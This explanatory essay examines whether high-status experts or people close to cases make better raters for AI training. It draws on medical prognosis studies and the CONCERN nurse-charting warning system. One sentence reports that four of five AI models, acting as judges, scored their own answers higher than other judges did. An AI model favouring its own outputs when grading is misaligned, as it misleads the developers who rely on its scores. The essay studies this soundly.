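# Status versus proximity: whose judgments should ground AI feedback

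## How human judgments enter AI training, and what status and proximity mean

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. This gives them fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but no particular tendency to give true answers rather than false ones, or safe answers rather than dangerous ones. Developers add that tendency later, using human judgments for most subjects. People write sample answers, choose the better of two answers, and create the marking schemes and tests that developers use to compare systems.

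A developer choosing these people for medical questions could go to professors and heads of department, who have high status. Status means standing in a field, in the form of rank, credentials, seniority, publications or reputation among peers. Or the developer could go to the nurses and junior doctors who work on the ward at night, or to patients, all of whom have proximity, meaning closeness to the cases being judged. Many professors still see patients, so status and proximity often go together. When they don't, the choice of judge can change what the system learns.

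### One medical question, from rater to model

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question from a medical training set of about 20,000 questions. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L (a measure of how much alkali his blood lacks). How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? The question comes with a reference label, the answer that counts as correct when developers train or score a system, which many papers call the ground truth. The label's calculation multiplies the deficit by the man's weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm.

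The simplest way to use human judgment here is to collect example answers. A rater (or annotator, meaning anyone who labels, compares or scores material for training or testing) writes a good reply to the question, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started this way when they built InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed users' instructions. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

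In the next step, raters compare pairs of answers. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down precisely what people want from an answer, so developers use people's preferences between answers instead. A rater might see one reply that recommends the full 780 mEq at once and another that recommends 150, and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how much raters would like it. The language model then answers new prompts, and the training adjusts it towards answers that score highly.

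The choice of raters affects how the system handles cases no rater ever sees. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on 33,000 prompts, then ran the last stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model to score the answers. If raters had liked the 780 mEq reply for its thorough arithmetic, the system would have carried that preference into the last stage. The method does change behaviour, since raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

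In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer directly, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers use such checks as rewards. A program can't check most medical advice this way. For fields without such checks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant forms of supervision, preferences and rubrics.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points. The one for the bicarbonate question has seven. Two are essential: the answer must apply the formula, and it must recommend about 150 mEq. Three more count as important (explain why the first dose is only partial, show the steps, use the patient's data correctly), one is optional, and the last penalizes an answer that keeps quiet about the risk of overcorrection. An AI judge, a second language model that does the marking, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In one version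 of the method the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w₇c₇) / (w₁ + … + w₇),

where w is the weight of a criterion and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of a pitfall 0.9, so the seven add up to 5.3. An answer that gets 780 right, uses the patient's data correctly and then recommends giving all of it at once would earn 1.7 of the 5.3 points, a reward of 0.32. An answer that does everything else well but recommends 100 mEq would earn 0.81, and would lose the missing point however good its reasons.

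GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the medical rubrics from the reference answers, and a smaller model did the marking. Any remaining human judgment is in the reference answer, and the figure of 150 carries over from there into every score. According to *JudgmentBench*, much work in this area assumes that rubrics derived this way are about as informative as those written by subject experts.

Developers also use test sets with reference labels to measure how good the finished system is. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, built one from 3,800 German exam-style questions, each with answers from five AI models. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten marked a core of 200 questions. Two marked each of the rest, and a tenth colleague stepped in where the pair reached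 no majority. The physicians' average agreement was 0.612 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent but far from unanimous, even though every physician could see the flashcard's own answer, which if anything should have increased agreement. Because only two physicians marked most questions, the label on a borderline answer could well depend on which two marked it.

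Physicians are expensive, so AI judges increasingly grade answers in tests as well as in training, and researchers check the judges against human labels. In the German study, the best AI judge reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, close to the comparable figure of 0.709 for the physicians themselves. This kappa measures agreement with the panel, so where the whole panel is wrong, an AI judge scores well by being wrong too. Four of the five models that graded their own answers gave those answers higher scores than judges from other model families did. Most of the AI judges also hardly ever abstained, whereas the physicians abstained more often as questions got harder.

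How well an AI judge appears to do can depend heavily on which humans it has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found 13 that reported simple agreement with experts, with a median of 83%. In one study, the same judge scored 83% when it had to match at least one expert and 51% when it had to match the majority. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion. This makes sense for the bicarbonate rubric, because a judge could be reliable on the arithmetic but poor at spotting a missing warning.

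### Contact, feedback and the conditions for reliable intuition

Proximity has two parts, contact and outcome feedback. Contact is time spent directly with the patient, machine, business or task being judged. Outcome feedback is learning, soon and clearly, whether one's earlier judgments were right. Contact often does not bring outcome feedback, though people tend to assume it does. A psychotherapist may spend hundreds of hours with a patient and know that patient very well, yet learn little, and late, about whether a long-term prediction came true. A weather forecaster can work entirely from instruments and charts, far from the town in the forecast, and still find out the next day whether it rained.

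The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about intuition. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that experience yields trustworthy intuition only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

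Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions for some judgments. Researchers found that these nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first the nurses couldn't explain how. Stock picking and long-range political forecasting fail the regularity condition, and neither a title nor years of close attention helps much when there is nothing stable to learn. If public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. In long-range political forecasting, highly educated and experienced experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

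Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his contact with them spread the disease and kept making his predictions come true.

Two further points bear on the choice of raters. Skill within a profession varies by task. An earlier review of which occupations show real expertise found nurses, physicians and auditors both among those who judge well and among those who judge badly. The question of whether nurses are better judges than doctors is therefore too broad to answer. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He remained just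 as confident after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decisions only under specifiable conditions. Kahneman and Klein set no threshold for how regular an environment must be or how quickly feedback must arrive. Their argument also concerns intuition, which a rater doesn't need when checking whether 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780. The conditions give good grounds for guessing where proximity will help, but whether it does in a given case has to be measured.

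Status is harder to place in this scheme. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who study decisions in the field most often identify experts by asking their peers, which is a measure of status. Kahneman and Klein accept this practice when there is evidence that the peers' consensus reflects real success. Firefighters' reputations may well meet that condition, since colleagues can see how far a fire spread.

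### What it means for a judge to be accurate

Suppose a nurse looks at 100 patients and names those she is worried about. Overnight, 20 of the patients get worse. She had named 12 of those 20, and 8 of the 80 who did not get worse.

Discrimination is how well a judge separates the cases that will have an outcome from those that will not. The usual measure is the C statistic, or AUC. If one patient who got worse and one who did not are picked at random, the C statistic is the chance that the judge rated the first as more at risk, counting ties as half. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The nurse's C statistic is 0.75.

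The likelihood ratio measures how much a single judgment should shift the odds. A ratio of 1 means that the judgment carries no information. The nurse worries about 60% of the patients who get worse and 10% of those who do not, so her worry has a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds that a patient will get worse are 1 to 4 before she speaks, and her worry raises them to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. If she voices no worry, the ratio is about 0.44, and the probability falls from 20% to 10%.

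AI judges can flag many answers as faulty without being good at telling good answers from bad. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to find medical answers that left out something a patient needed to stay safe. On 540 answers that clinicians had already marked, the models' C statistics ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Adding worked examples to the instructions often made the models flag many more answers as incomplete, but barely changed the C statistic. Stronger models exist now, so these results are weak evidence about the best current judges.

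Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the nurse had put the risk at 90% for each patient she worried about, she would have been badly calibrated, since only 60% of them got worse. Her C statistic would have been the same, because she would have ranked the patients in the same order. Calibration matters for training whenever developers use a rater's stated probabilities as targets.

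When a developer pools several judges, averaging shrinks noise, which is error that varies from judge to judge or from one day to the next. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 demonstration in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. A statistician modeled each clinician's habits, and the model nearly always beat that clinician on new cases. The model had no extra knowledge, but it applied the clinician's rules the same way every time.

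Shared bias is error in the same direction across a whole rater pool, the group from which a developer draws raters for a task. Suppose five doctors recommend 100, 130, 150, 170 and 200 mEq for the man with acid blood, an average of 150. If 150 is right, the differences were noise and averaging removed them. But if the right dose is 100, the average is 50 too high because all five learned from the same outdated textbook, and adding fifty more doctors who read that textbook will not bring it down. High agreement among raters does not rule out shared bias. Developers can detect it with seed questions, which are test questions with known answers, and may reduce it by adding raters whose training and daily work differ.

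### Three roles for a rater

All of these measures make sense only if there is something to be accurate about. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers often leave this unclear, and distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, raters stand in for the system's designers and judge as the designers would if they had the time. In the evidence role, raters inform the designers about plain facts or about what a community believes. In the authority role, raters represent the public, and their judgments are binding because of who they are. Each role requires different raters and different ways of checking their work.

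| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Match with the designers' own answers, or agreement among raters |
| Evidence about a fact | People with knowledge of the subject | Agreement among raters |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people with a good sense of those views | Not by agreement, since real differences of opinion are part of the finding |
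| Authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement or by match with the designers |

Coyne places the correctness of a medication dose in the evidence role, where comparing accuracy can settle who should judge. If ward nurses predict outcomes better than professors do, the developer has a reason to prefer the nurses, whatever the professors' standing. In the other roles, greater accuracy is not a reason to prefer one judge over another. A developer who wants raters to extend the company's taste in tone needs people who can imitate that taste, and a rater with better judgment than the designers would be unhelpful. A representative panel that decides whether a chatbot should take sides in a political dispute keeps its claim to decide even though a panel of political scientists would know more.

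A task that involves a question of fact can still require judgments from more than one role. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether to decline is a question of legitimacy, which Coyne assigns to the authority role. Medical answers also mix the roles. The safe first dose of bicarbonate is a question of fact, while how bluntly to tell a family about the risks is partly a question of what patients want. Coyne advises splitting such a task into its parts and recruiting separately for each. This costs more and leaves open how to weigh the parts against one another.

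Some combinations fail, as when a developer claims the authority of a representative public while removing raters who disagree with the company. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People respect a jury, for example, both because it tends to find the truth and because of how the court selected its members.

For questions of fact, Coyne asks that raters have some credential as knowers, and mentions first-hand knowledge, testimony and expertise without ranking them. A professor and a night nurse could both qualify. Whom to believe about a particular kind of case depends on how often each is right about such cases.

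## Senior doctors and bedside nurses predicting survival in intensive care

Intensive care is a good setting for comparing status with proximity. The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of a patient, has higher rank and longer training, while the nurse spends whole shifts at the bedside. Both judge whether the patient will live, and anyone can check their predictions a few months later.

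Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran this comparison in 2013 and 2014, in five intensive care units at three Philadelphia hospitals. They enrolled 303 patients who were on their third to sixth day in intensive care and had needed a ventilator, drugs to support their circulation, or both. Each patient's attending physician and bedside nurse answered six yes-or-no questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. One question was whether the patient would leave hospital alive, and the other five were about the patient's state six months later. Forty-seven physicians and 128 nurses took part. An assistant who did not know the predictions then contacted the survivors or their relatives, and the researchers established what had happened to 299 patients, of whom 130 had died.

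The C statistics were as follows.

| Outcome | Physicians | Nurses | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.67 | 0.68 | .81 |
| Death within six months | 0.76 | 0.69 | .02 |
| Not back in original home | 0.70 | 0.67 | .24 |
| Unable to use the toilet alone | 0.72 | 0.70 | .57 |
| Unable to climb ten stairs | 0.68 | 0.67 | .93 |
| Impaired thinking or memory | 0.61 | 0.55 | .13 |

Physicians were significantly better than nurses at predicting only one of the six outcomes, death within six months. That difference could be due to chance. If the groups were equally accurate and the six tests independent, at least one P value of .02 or lower would turn up about 11% of the time. Still, physicians also had the higher figure on four of the other five outcomes.

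For death within six months, a physician's prediction of death had a likelihood ratio of 5.9 and a prediction of survival 0.41, compared with 4.2 and 0.56 for nurses. These ratios imply that the two groups differed mainly in how many deaths they foresaw, about 63% for physicians and 51% for nurses, while both wrongly expected death for 11 or 12% of the survivors.

Physicians foresaw only 29 of the 69 hospital deaths and were better at predicting outcomes at six months. If feedback improves judgment, one might expect the opposite, because staff learn about hospital deaths soonest. The two outcomes probably differ in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence against the value of feedback, but it doesn't support it either.

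### Confidence and agreement

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than it had been for Kahneman when he assessed officer candidates. When physicians rated their confidence at 4 or 5, their C statistic for death within six months was 0.90, compared with 0.70 when they were less sure. For nurses the figures were 0.77 and 0.63. Physicians were confident about 120 patients, of whom 40 died, so the starting odds of death were 1 to 2. A confident prediction of death had a likelihood ratio of 33, which raised those odds to 33 to 2, or a probability of 94%. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 8 to 131, so the probability could be from about 81% to 98%. For predictions about thinking and memory, confidence made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. A developer who wants to give more weight to confident raters would have to check, for each question, whether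 they are more accurate when they are confident.

The researchers also looked at cases where the physician and nurse agreed and both were confident. For death within six months, there were only 66 such patients. The likelihood ratio of a joint prediction of death was 40, but the interval ran from 6 to 284, so the result is hard to distinguish from the 33 for confident physicians alone. Agreement seemed to add more on other outcomes, such as failure to return home, where the ratio was 15, compared with 5.6 for confident physicians alone.

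In *Power and limitations of daily prognostications of death* (2011), Meadow, Pohlman and colleagues asked attendings, two grades of junior doctor and nurses every day whether each of 560 patients would die in hospital. At least one person predicted death in hospital for 206 patients, of whom 107 died there. Everyone predicted it on at least one day for 94 patients, of whom 79 died. Unanimous predictions were right more often, but they identified fewer of the deaths and were no better overall at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive.

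In Philadelphia, adding physicians' and nurses' predictions and confidence to a statistical model based on clinical data improved its predictions of death in hospital, death within six months and return home. Clinicians evidently noticed things that the severity scores did not capture. But the researchers added both groups' predictions at the same time, so a developer cannot tell from the result how much the nurses contributed beyond what the physicians already knew.

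### What separates the two groups besides rank

The six-month result does not show that status matters more than proximity, because the physicians had several advantages at once. In 65% of cases the nurse had spent only one day with the patient, whereas every physician had spent at least two and 69% had spent three or more. The nurses' median age was 29 and the physicians' was 41. About two-thirds of the nurses had graduated less than ten years earlier, compared with about one in ten of the physicians. Nurses probably spent more hours with the patient on any given day, but the researchers counted days. The physicians therefore had more rank, training, experience and days of contact, while the nurses may have had more hours, and nobody can say which of these differences produced the gap.

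An older study roughly separates medical training from experience of intensive care. Copeland-Fields, Griffin and colleagues (2001), in *Comparison of outcome predictions made by physicians, by nurses*, collected predictions from emergency physicians, intensive care physicians and intensive care nurses as patients entered the unit. The intensive care physicians were the most accurate, and the nurses were as accurate as the emergency physicians. The nurses' familiarity with this kind of patient seems to have made up for their shorter training. The evidence is thin, though, because the analysis covered only 85 of the 235 patients.

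The widest gap between physicians and nurses comes from a hospital in Shanghai. In *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that physicians predicted 28-day survival correctly 90.1% of the time and nurses 64.4%. Only 15.1% of the 312 patients died, so predicting survival for every patient would have been correct about 85% of the time, some five points below the physicians. Nurses with less than five years in intensive care were right 52.7% of the time. Because so few patients died, most of these nurses' errors must have been predictions of death for patients who survived.

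In Shanghai, more senior nurses predicted more accurately, but more senior physicians did not. Physicians were right about 90% of the time whether they had two years in intensive care or twenty. Nurses with more than ten years reached 92.7%, about level with the physicians. But only three nurses had that much experience, and only 15 of the unit's 60 nurses took part, mostly because the others doubted that they could predict. Huang and colleagues add that experienced nurses often looked after less severely ill patients, which may have made them better observers or just given them a different prediction task. The percentage of correct answers is also a poor measure when giving the same answer for every patient would be right 85% of the time, and the study reported no C statistics.

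### Whether the pattern holds elsewhere

Larger and more recent studies give more consistent results. Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (*Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, 2023) asked a nurse, a junior doctor and an attending to estimate each patient's probability of survival in five units in Austria, France and Switzerland. In the Netherlands, Cox, Onrust and colleagues (*The simple observational critical care studies*, 2021) collected yes-or-no predictions from a student, a nurse and a physician within three hours of admission. Two smaller studies are Radtke, Pfister and colleagues (*Is 'gut feeling' by medical staff better than validated scores*, 2017) and Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (*Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians and impact of ICU experience*, 2022).

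Two more studies looked at patients arriving at the hospital. Brabrand, Hallas and Knudsen (2014), in *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality*, studied emergency admissions in Denmark. Coulon, Bourmorck and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of the “Surprise Question” in Predicting Long-Term Mortality Among Older Patients*, asked staff in two Belgian emergency departments whether they would be surprised if a patient aged 75 or over died within a year.

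| Study | Patients | Death | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeck and colleagues | 961 | Within 28 days | 0.74 | 0.78 junior, 0.75 attending |
| Cox and colleagues | 827 | In hospital | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Radtke and colleagues | 66 | In hospital | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bogaert and colleagues | 162 | In the unit | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Brabrand and colleagues | 2,848 admissions | In hospital | 0.82 | 0.76 |
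| Coulon and colleagues | 291 | Within one year | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In all four intensive care studies the doctors have the higher figure, as they did for death within six months in Philadelphia. The margin is usually small. Boeck and colleagues found a significant difference between junior doctors and nurses (P = .009) but not between attendings and nurses (P = .08). Doctors do seem to have a slight advantage in intensive care, but it disappears when the predictions are made as patients arrive at the hospital.

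In the Danish unit, the nursing staff had more experience than the doctors, with a median of 7.4 years against 3.8. The nursing staff worked only in that unit, while most of the doctors also had duties elsewhere. Nursing assistants, with about two years of training, scored 0.885, at least as high as any other group. Brabrand and colleagues showed that the usual order can disappear when the nurses are more experienced, but they did not establish that nurses are better, because the doctors assessed far fewer patients and the intervals overlap.

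Rank among doctors made little difference in any of these studies. Attendings did no better than junior doctors in the European study, and Coulon and colleagues found 0.69 for senior emergency physicians and 0.70 for junior ones. *Physicians’ ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients* (Ramos, Dias and Forte, 2018) analysed 2,374 referrals to intensive care in Brazil and found that level of expertise had no effect. Doctors therefore seem to have their advantage over nurses from early in their careers.

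The edge may come from differences in what each group knows. Boeck and colleagues suggest that nurses know more about a patient's life and social history but mostly don't know all the examination results. If so, the edge might shrink when both groups read the same written case, as raters of AI answers do. Nurses would also lose what they see at the bedside.

The European study also shows a bias shared by nurses, junior doctors and attendings. When they put the chance of survival between 0 and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher. Averaging their estimates would have left this error in place, but combining the estimates with an objective severity score reduced it.

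### Predictions that bring about the outcome

Physicians also have more say than nurses over whether life support continues. If a physician expects a patient to die and advises the family to stop the ventilator, the patient's death makes the prediction correct even if the patient could have recovered.

Rocker, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, followed 851 ventilated patients in 15 centres and collected daily estimates from physicians and nurses. A physician's estimate of a less than 10% chance of survival predicted death even after the researchers adjusted for severity of illness, but the same estimate from a nurse did not. Staff also withdrew ventilation, circulatory drugs and dialysis more often after physicians gave such an estimate. The data therefore don't show whether physicians saw something that nurses missed or whether the physicians'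 pessimism led to the deaths.

Predictions can discriminate well and still harm patients when doctors act on them, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved for statistical models that guide treatment in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Suppose a unit treats 50 sturdy patients, of whom 40 survive, and 50 frail ones, of whom 30 survive. A model that ranks the sturdy above the frail has a C statistic of 0.62. If the unit then stops treating frail patients because of their worse outlook, and only 10 of them survive, the C statistic rises to 0.80 although 20 more people have died. A calibration check would catch this model, because it gave frail patients a 60% chance of survival and only 20% survived, but would miss a doctor who predicted 20% because he expected treatment to stop.

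It is hard to know how often withdrawing treatment deprives a patient of a real chance of recovery. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 comatose patients who had died, mostly after staff limited or withdrew treatment. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery with continued treatment at 1% or more. With three or more experts per case, that threshold is easy to meet, and the median estimate was below 1%. But in 31% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 5% or more. Experts from the treating hospital were more pessimistic than outsiders, perhaps because they knew the local patients better, or because they had learned from deaths that local practice had helped to cause.

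The risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on how clear the prognosis is. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (2025) reports that this risk was negligible for cardiac arrest patients who met at least two guideline criteria for a poor outcome. Among patients with an indeterminate prognosis, withdrawal was associated with a lower likelihood of good recovery. A second opinion would also be most useful for these patients.

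Withdrawing treatment also keeps doctors from learning whether their predictions were right. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a 62-year-old man in a coma whose doctors expect a very poor recovery and, with his family, decide to end treatment. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, the doctors will never find out. A senior physician can therefore grow more confident over many such cases without predicting more accurately.

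The Philadelphia researchers thought this effect was small in their data because physicians had predicted so few of the hospital deaths. They also thought it mattered less for six-month outcomes, which is less convincing, since more than half of the patients who died within six months died in hospital. A better reason to doubt that withdrawal explains the physicians' lead is that they had no lead in predicting hospital deaths, where the effect of withdrawal should have been largest.

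A developer who scores doctors and nurses against recorded deaths would need to know which deaths followed withdrawal of treatment. Excluding those patients does not solve the problem because, as Elmer and colleagues point out, the remaining patients are no longer representative. Outcomes among survivors are less exposed to the problem, since ending treatment does not make a prediction that someone will be unable to climb stairs come true. Physicians and nurses did not differ significantly on the three such outcomes measured in Philadelphia, each in about 165 patients.

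## Nurses' worry as a warning on hospital wards, and a model built on it

In intensive care, doctors were slightly better than nurses at predicting survival, often weeks or months ahead. Nurses on ordinary wards judge whether a patient is getting worse now. They usually find out within a day or so whether their worry was justified, so they seem to meet the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for reliable intuition.

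In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) tested how useful nurses' worry is as a warning at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. After ten focus groups with ward staff, they chose a score from 0 to 4. A nurse gives 0 or 1 to a patient who does not seem to be deteriorating, and 2, 3 or 4 as worry increases. Nurses on two medical and two surgical units scored every patient at the start of each shift, and again whenever their worry changed. They returned 93% of the expected forms, which covered 3,185 patients over 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift).

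Nurses were seldom very worried. About three-quarters of the scores at the start of a shift were 0, and only 82 were 3 or 4. The researchers counted a possible deterioration whenever a nurse gave a 3 or 4, or gave a 2 and asked someone to come and see the patient, which happened 492 times. A physician, an experienced nurse and a third clinician, none of whom had been in contact with the patient, then reviewed each case without knowing the score. In 380 cases (77%), at least two of the three agreed that the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a bedside assessment by a physician. The reviewers' profession made little difference, as the physician dissented in 33 of the confirmed cases and the nurse in 32.

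The worry score also strongly predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 (confidence interval 15.2 to 20.9), and a score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4 (27.1 to 60.1). But only 0.15% of patients needed a transfer on an average day, so even a score of 4 raises the risk to just 5.8%. Many of the patients with that score who were not transferred may still have been deteriorating, since staff can often treat a patient on the ward.

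The score's C statistic for transfer was 0.92 or 0.96, depending on how finely the researchers divided the scale. Nurses in Philadelphia achieved 0.68 for death in hospital, but their task was very different. Most patients on a ward are stable and easy to rank below someone who is struggling to breathe, whereas the Philadelphia nurses were judging intensive care patients, all of whom were seriously ill.

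Reviewers confirmed 68% of the events flagged by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those flagged by more experienced nurses (P = .04). The difference may arise because nurses learn from seeing what happens to their patients, or because new nurses are more cautious and flag more borderline patients. The reviewers looked only at patients whom a nurse had flagged, so we don't know how many deteriorations each group missed, which we would need to tell these explanations apart.

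For 611 patient-shifts, the charge nurse, an experienced nurse who oversees the unit, also scored the patient. The two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But about 98% of scores at the start of a shift were 0 or 1, and two nurses who assigned scores at random in those proportions would agree about 96% of the time. Unless the charge nurses saw an unusually sick group, we can learn little from their agreement. The study shows that nurses' worry is informative, but no doctor scored the same patients, so we can't tell whether it is more informative than a doctor's.

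### Whether worry causes the transfers it predicts

Nurses usually act on their worry. They called a provider (usually a physician assistant, a nurse practitioner or a junior doctor) in 93% of cases when their worry rose to 2, and in 98% when it rose to 4. If the call leads to an examination and then a transfer, the worry has helped to cause the transfer it predicted. The same problem arises in intensive care when doctors' pessimism leads them to end treatment.

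However, a call often didn't bring a provider to the bedside. Providers came in 29% of cases when worry rose to 2, 38% when it rose to 3 and 43% when it rose to 4, the highest level. Some of these patients will have seen a rapid response team instead, a group of clinicians who go to patients in sudden trouble.

Calls to that team are the outcome most exposed to circularity, because worry is the most common reason staff call it. In 63% of cases, a score of 4 preceded such a call within a day. Transfers are less exposed because someone other than the nurse has to agree to them. The reviewers' verdicts are another partial check because the reviewers judged the patient's condition rather than the staff's response. But they could read the whole record, including what happened after the nurse called.

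Cardiac arrest is a better test, because a phone call can't cause one. The Mayo data include only seven calls for resuscitation, too few to analyse. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a much larger dataset of 1.5 million pager messages between clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering 111,346 hospital stays. They excluded every message from the three hours before an event so that the model couldn't learn from announcements that a patient was going to intensive care. They then combined the model with the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely used risk score.

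The combined model did best on cardiac arrests, with C statistics of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for transfers and 0.71 to 0.73 for rapid response calls. If the messages had mainly predicted events that they had themselves prompted, the model should have done best on rapid response calls and worst on cardiac arrests. This is some evidence that clinicians' concern tracks real danger, though the Epic index may account for much of the success with arrests, and not all the messages came from nurses.

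Calls can also make nurses look less accurate than they are. If a nurse calls early and the doctor treats the patient, who then recovers on the ward, the nurse's worry counts as a false alarm in any analysis of transfers.

### How CONCERN turns charting into a warning

The worry score requires nurses to fill in a form for every patient on every shift and to put a number on something they may find hard to explain. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is an early warning system that infers the same kind of worry from the records nurses already keep. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in three steps. Researchers first look for patterns in how staff use the record system. They then interpret those patterns as signs of what staff know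 or suspect, with help from people who know the work. Finally, they use the patterns in a model that predicts patient outcomes.

Suppose a patient needs extra oxygen. The nurse turns up the supply a little every hour, and the oxygen reading stays normal. A warning score based on vital signs doesn't react to a normal reading, even though the patient is getting worse. The nurse, however, is checking more often than the rules require and adding comments beside the readings so that the doctor will notice. CONCERN detects the extra checks and comments.

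The model uses the number of vital-sign entries but not their values, so a breathing rate of 14 and a breathing rate of 34 each count as one measurement. The 2021 version counted measurements of heart rate, breathing, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen over the previous 12 hours, along with the comments nurses attached to them. It also counted nurses' notes, the as-needed medicines they gave and the scheduled medicines they held back. It separated entries made at usual times from those made at unusual times, because an extra check in the middle of the night is more informative than a routine one. Language software also searched the notes for 21 topics, such as abnormal mental state or general concern.

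The developers trained the model on what later happened to patients. For the version in the trial described below, they used 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019. The model learned to predict from patterns of charting in the last 24 hours whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24. Deterioration meant death, cardiac arrest, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call, whichever came first.

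On the ward, the system updates each patient's risk every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, which every nurse and prescriber on the team can see. Clicking on the icon shows the reasons. Nurses have no extra forms to fill in and aren't asked for their opinion.

CONCERN therefore uses proximity in an unusual way. It uses the decisions nurses make at the bedside rather than the judgments they would state as hired raters. Later events serve as the reference label, so no senior clinician has to decide which worries were justified. But those events include rapid response calls, which nurses often start themselves, so the model has partly learned to predict what worried nurses will do next.

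Rossetti and colleagues compared the system with two common scores based on vital signs, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). In a statistical model that included all three, a red CONCERN score multiplied the hazard of deterioration (the risk at any given moment) by 6.69 relative to a low score. High MEWS and NEWS scores multiplied it by 1.74 and 1.59. An event was about as likely 48 hours after a red CONCERN score as it was 6 hours after a high MEWS or NEWS score. The developers describe this difference as 42 hours' earlier warning, but the icon does not necessarily turn red 42 hours before other alarms for every patient.

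Clinicians who tried a prototype in simulations pointed out that nurses on a busy shift often chart in batches, hours after the event, so the signal can arrive late. Rossetti and colleagues say software can detect late charting. They also acknowledge that it's not always possible to tell an expert's extra check from a beginner's. Nurses who know how the score works could also chart more to get a doctor's attention, which might be useful at first but would weaken the link between charting and risk.

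### The trial in 74 hospital units

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested whether the icon helped patients. They randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States, 37 to show the score and 37 to carry on as usual. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. Both groups had the same hospital policies for responding to a deteriorating patient.

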